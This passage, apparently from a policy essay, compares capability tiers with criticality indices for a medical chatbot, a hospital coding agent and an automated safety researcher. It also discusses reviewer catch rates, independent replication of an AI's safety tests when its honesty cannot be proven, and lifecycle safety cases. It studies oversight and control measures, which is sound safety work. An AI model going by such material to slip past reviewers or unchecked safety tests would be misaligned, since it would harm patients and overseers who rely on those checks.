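|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tier | High in two areas | High in two areas | High in two areas |
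| Main safeguards from the tier | Misuse filters and protection of the weights | The same | Protection of the weights, and probably safeguards against misalignment |
| Worst accident | A user follows fatal medical advice | Patients receive fatal doses | Safety tests miss a catastrophic flaw in the next model |
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Control category | Influential | Redundant fault tolerant if people and automatic checks stop errors, autonomous if they don't | Autonomous |
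| Criticality index | 3 | 2 or 1 | 1 |

The capability tier works better for the chatbot. An index of 3 accounts for the risk that a person will follow bad advice, but not the risk that someone will get useful help with a weapon. The misuse filters have to apply to everyone, because the developer can't tell beforehand which user is an attacker.

The capability tier leaves out the coding agent's main danger, which is an incorrect change to the hospital's drug-ordering software. Misuse filters don't check for such errors. Suppose the agent proposes 300 changes a day, and one in 1,000 would cause a dangerous dose. If reviewers catch 60% of the dangerous changes, one gets through about every eight days, compared with about one a year if they catch 99%. Patients' safety depends heavily on that catch rate, which the tier doesn't measure.

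If the company replaces the model with a weaker one that is below every capability threshold, the tier's safeguards are no longer required. The agent makes more mistakes but can still change the same drug-ordering software, so its criticality index stays at 1 or 2. If safeguards depended only on capability, a company could reduce its safety duties by choosing a less competent model for a dangerous job.

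The automated researcher should get strict treatment under both methods, but for different reasons and at different times. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement depends on how much the model helps researchers. Under the military index, the strictest duties begin when the developer lets the model run safety tests without supervision, even if it does only 5% of the company's research. Anthropic's misalignment threshold comes closest to grading this deployment because it depends on how heavily people rely on the model and what it can access.

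The developer could reduce the researcher's authority by having a separate team repeat the safety tests on its own computers. EASA takes the same approach to AI tools that companies use in their own work. Repeating the tests would take time and money, but the developer wouldn't need to prove that the model is honest. If nobody can repeat or check the work, a ceiling would rule out this use of the model until better evidence exists.

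Toh and Jain would combine the scales by rating a system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences in its field, and its use and safety record, then placing it in the highest of three tiers that any one rating indicates. If the model in the example counts as frontier-level, all three jobs are in Tier 3. The rule sensibly prevents a developer from lowering the tier by calling a dangerous model educational. But it also gives the chatbot and the coding agent the same grade, so the grade doesn't show what each one needs.

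Keeping both grades and attaching different duties to each would be more useful. The capability tier would determine how well the developer must protect the model against theft and misuse. The grade for consequence and authority would determine how much evidence of reliability the deploying company needs, who checks it, and what the agent may do without approval. The chatbot would need strong misuse safeguards and moderate evidence of reliability. The coding agent would need the same safeguards, extensive tests of its changes, and measurements of how well its reviewers perform.

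### Who would write the list of evidence?

A level is useful only if it determines what a developer must do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan see a possible parallel between SILs and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's capability levels, but note that SILs are usually backed by industry standards. They suggest writing equivalent standards for particular frontier hazards, though they acknowledge that safety engineers have long had reservations about SILs.

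In the meantime, frontier developers rely on safety cases. Feakins and colleagues criticize safety case research for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and passing the final tests is only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want frontier developers to begin the safety case before training and continue it until they retire the model.

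Their example of a biological weapons risk shows what this might involve. The developer starts with the training data, which contain dangerous information that nobody can remove completely. It then trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds another safeguard for requests that still get through, and names someone who accepts responsibility for the remaining risk. At each step, the developer has to record why it didn't do more. UK safety law similarly requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

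A safety case suits a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves the developer to decide how much evidence is enough. ISO/PAS 8800 has the same weakness. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety cases into rigid standards, because a safety case should fit its particular system. A short list of minimum evidence for each level would preserve most of that flexibility. For the strictest level, it might include tests by an outside team, a measurement of how often any human reviewer catches problems, and proof that the agent can't exceed its permissions. The developer would still have to argue that this evidence was enough for its system, and an assessor could reject the argument even if every item was there.
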